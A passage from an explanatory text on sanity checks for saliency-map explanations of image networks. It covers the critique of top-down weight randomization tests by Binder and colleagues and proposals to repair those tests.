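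The randomized image network is also much less smooth than the trained one, and the sum that approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients becomes inaccurate when the gradients fluctuate wildly. Completeness requires the total score to equal the change in output, but the squared gap between them rose from 2.8 for the trained network to more than 12 million partway through the randomization. Some of that increase may reflect larger outputs, but part of the change in the maps is probably numerical error rather than sensitivity to what the network computes.

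### What randomizing from the top leaves in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticize the randomization test in more detail. They started from evidence that conflicts with its results. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies, one at a time, and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. Over 1,000 images, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But in the randomization test, Guided Backpropagation did worse than those three methods.

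One reason they give is that ranking methods by how much their maps change favors noisy methods. SSIM and rank correlation are both low when two maps are unrelated, as two maps of independent random noise are. The gradient of a deep ReLU network resembles noise, and the results fit this explanation. After Binder and colleagues scaled the maps to a common magnitude, the mean squared difference between the gradient's maps before and after randomization was close to 2, the value for unrelated maps with an average of zero.

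Their other reason is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the unrandomized lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a good method should give it a score of zero before and after the randomization. When they randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, LRP still gave little relevance to the surface of a lake and to grass.

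Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one neuron's activation is ten times another's and both get random, normally distributed weights. If the stronger one contributes positively, their theorem gives a chance of only about 3% that the weaker one contributes more. A hundred weak neurons together would contribute more than the strong one 25% of the time. Image regions that cause strong activations are therefore likely to stand out whatever the upper weights are.

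ResNets preserve even more, because their skip connections copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single late layer of ResNet-34, the new class scores correlated strongly with the original ones, because most of the signal bypassed the layer through the skip connection. LRP's map barely changed, as it should have, since the network still did nearly the same thing.

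These arguments are convincing about partial similarity, and they make it hard to justify ranking methods by SSIM. They are less convincing as a defence of maps that hardly change at all. The network's strong activations are the same whether or not DeepLIFT lets positive and negative scores mix, but only the version that separates them converged in the tests by Sixt and colleagues, so the method must be the cause there. Zheng and colleagues also explained VGG-16 using only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations and then only the weakest 10% of those above zero. The maps differed when they did this in an early layer but not in the higher layers, so large activations can't be the whole explanation.

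Good results on the blurring test don't vindicate these methods either, because a map can identify influential pixels without distinguishing the reasons for one class from those for another. Zheng and colleagues point out that pixels with high scores in an aligned map tend to activate many neurons, so removing them will disrupt almost any decision. Binder and colleagues concede that the blurring test is imperfect, because it uses unrealistic images and its results depend on how regions are removed. Most of Binder's group also helped introduce LRP, one of the methods that do poorly on the randomization test, though their arguments don't depend on their involvement.

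### Repairing the test

All of these critics accept that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods that pass. They also prefer signed scores. They report that Sundararajan and Taly, two of the creators of Integrated Gradients, replied to the original study in 2018 by testing the method with signed scores, and that it passed. This agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' own published signed rank correlations. Passing with signed scores doesn't help a user who sees only a map of absolute values.

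Another suggestion is to scale the maps differently. Adebayo and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute value, which depends on a single pixel and can vary a lot between networks. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the root mean square of all the scores, which is more stable. Zheng and colleagues cite work that reduces the effect of noise by sampling.

The more ambitious repairs try to measure only the change that should happen. A tester could leave out pixels that the unrandomized layers don't respond to, or subtract the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. Binder and colleagues admit that these corrections are hard to define formally or have to be adapted to each architecture, so the same test would no longer work for every network. They think randomizing from the bottom might be more informative, because it removes the strong activations that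 otherwise survive, but they don't try it.

Comparing a method's maps for two classes avoids several of these problems, because the network keeps its trained weights and so behaves realistically. The comparison still has to allow for features that matter to both classes, and noise can make two maps look different. But if the network's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" depend on different evidence and a method gives nearly the same map for both, neither the choice of task nor an implausible random network can explain the similarity.
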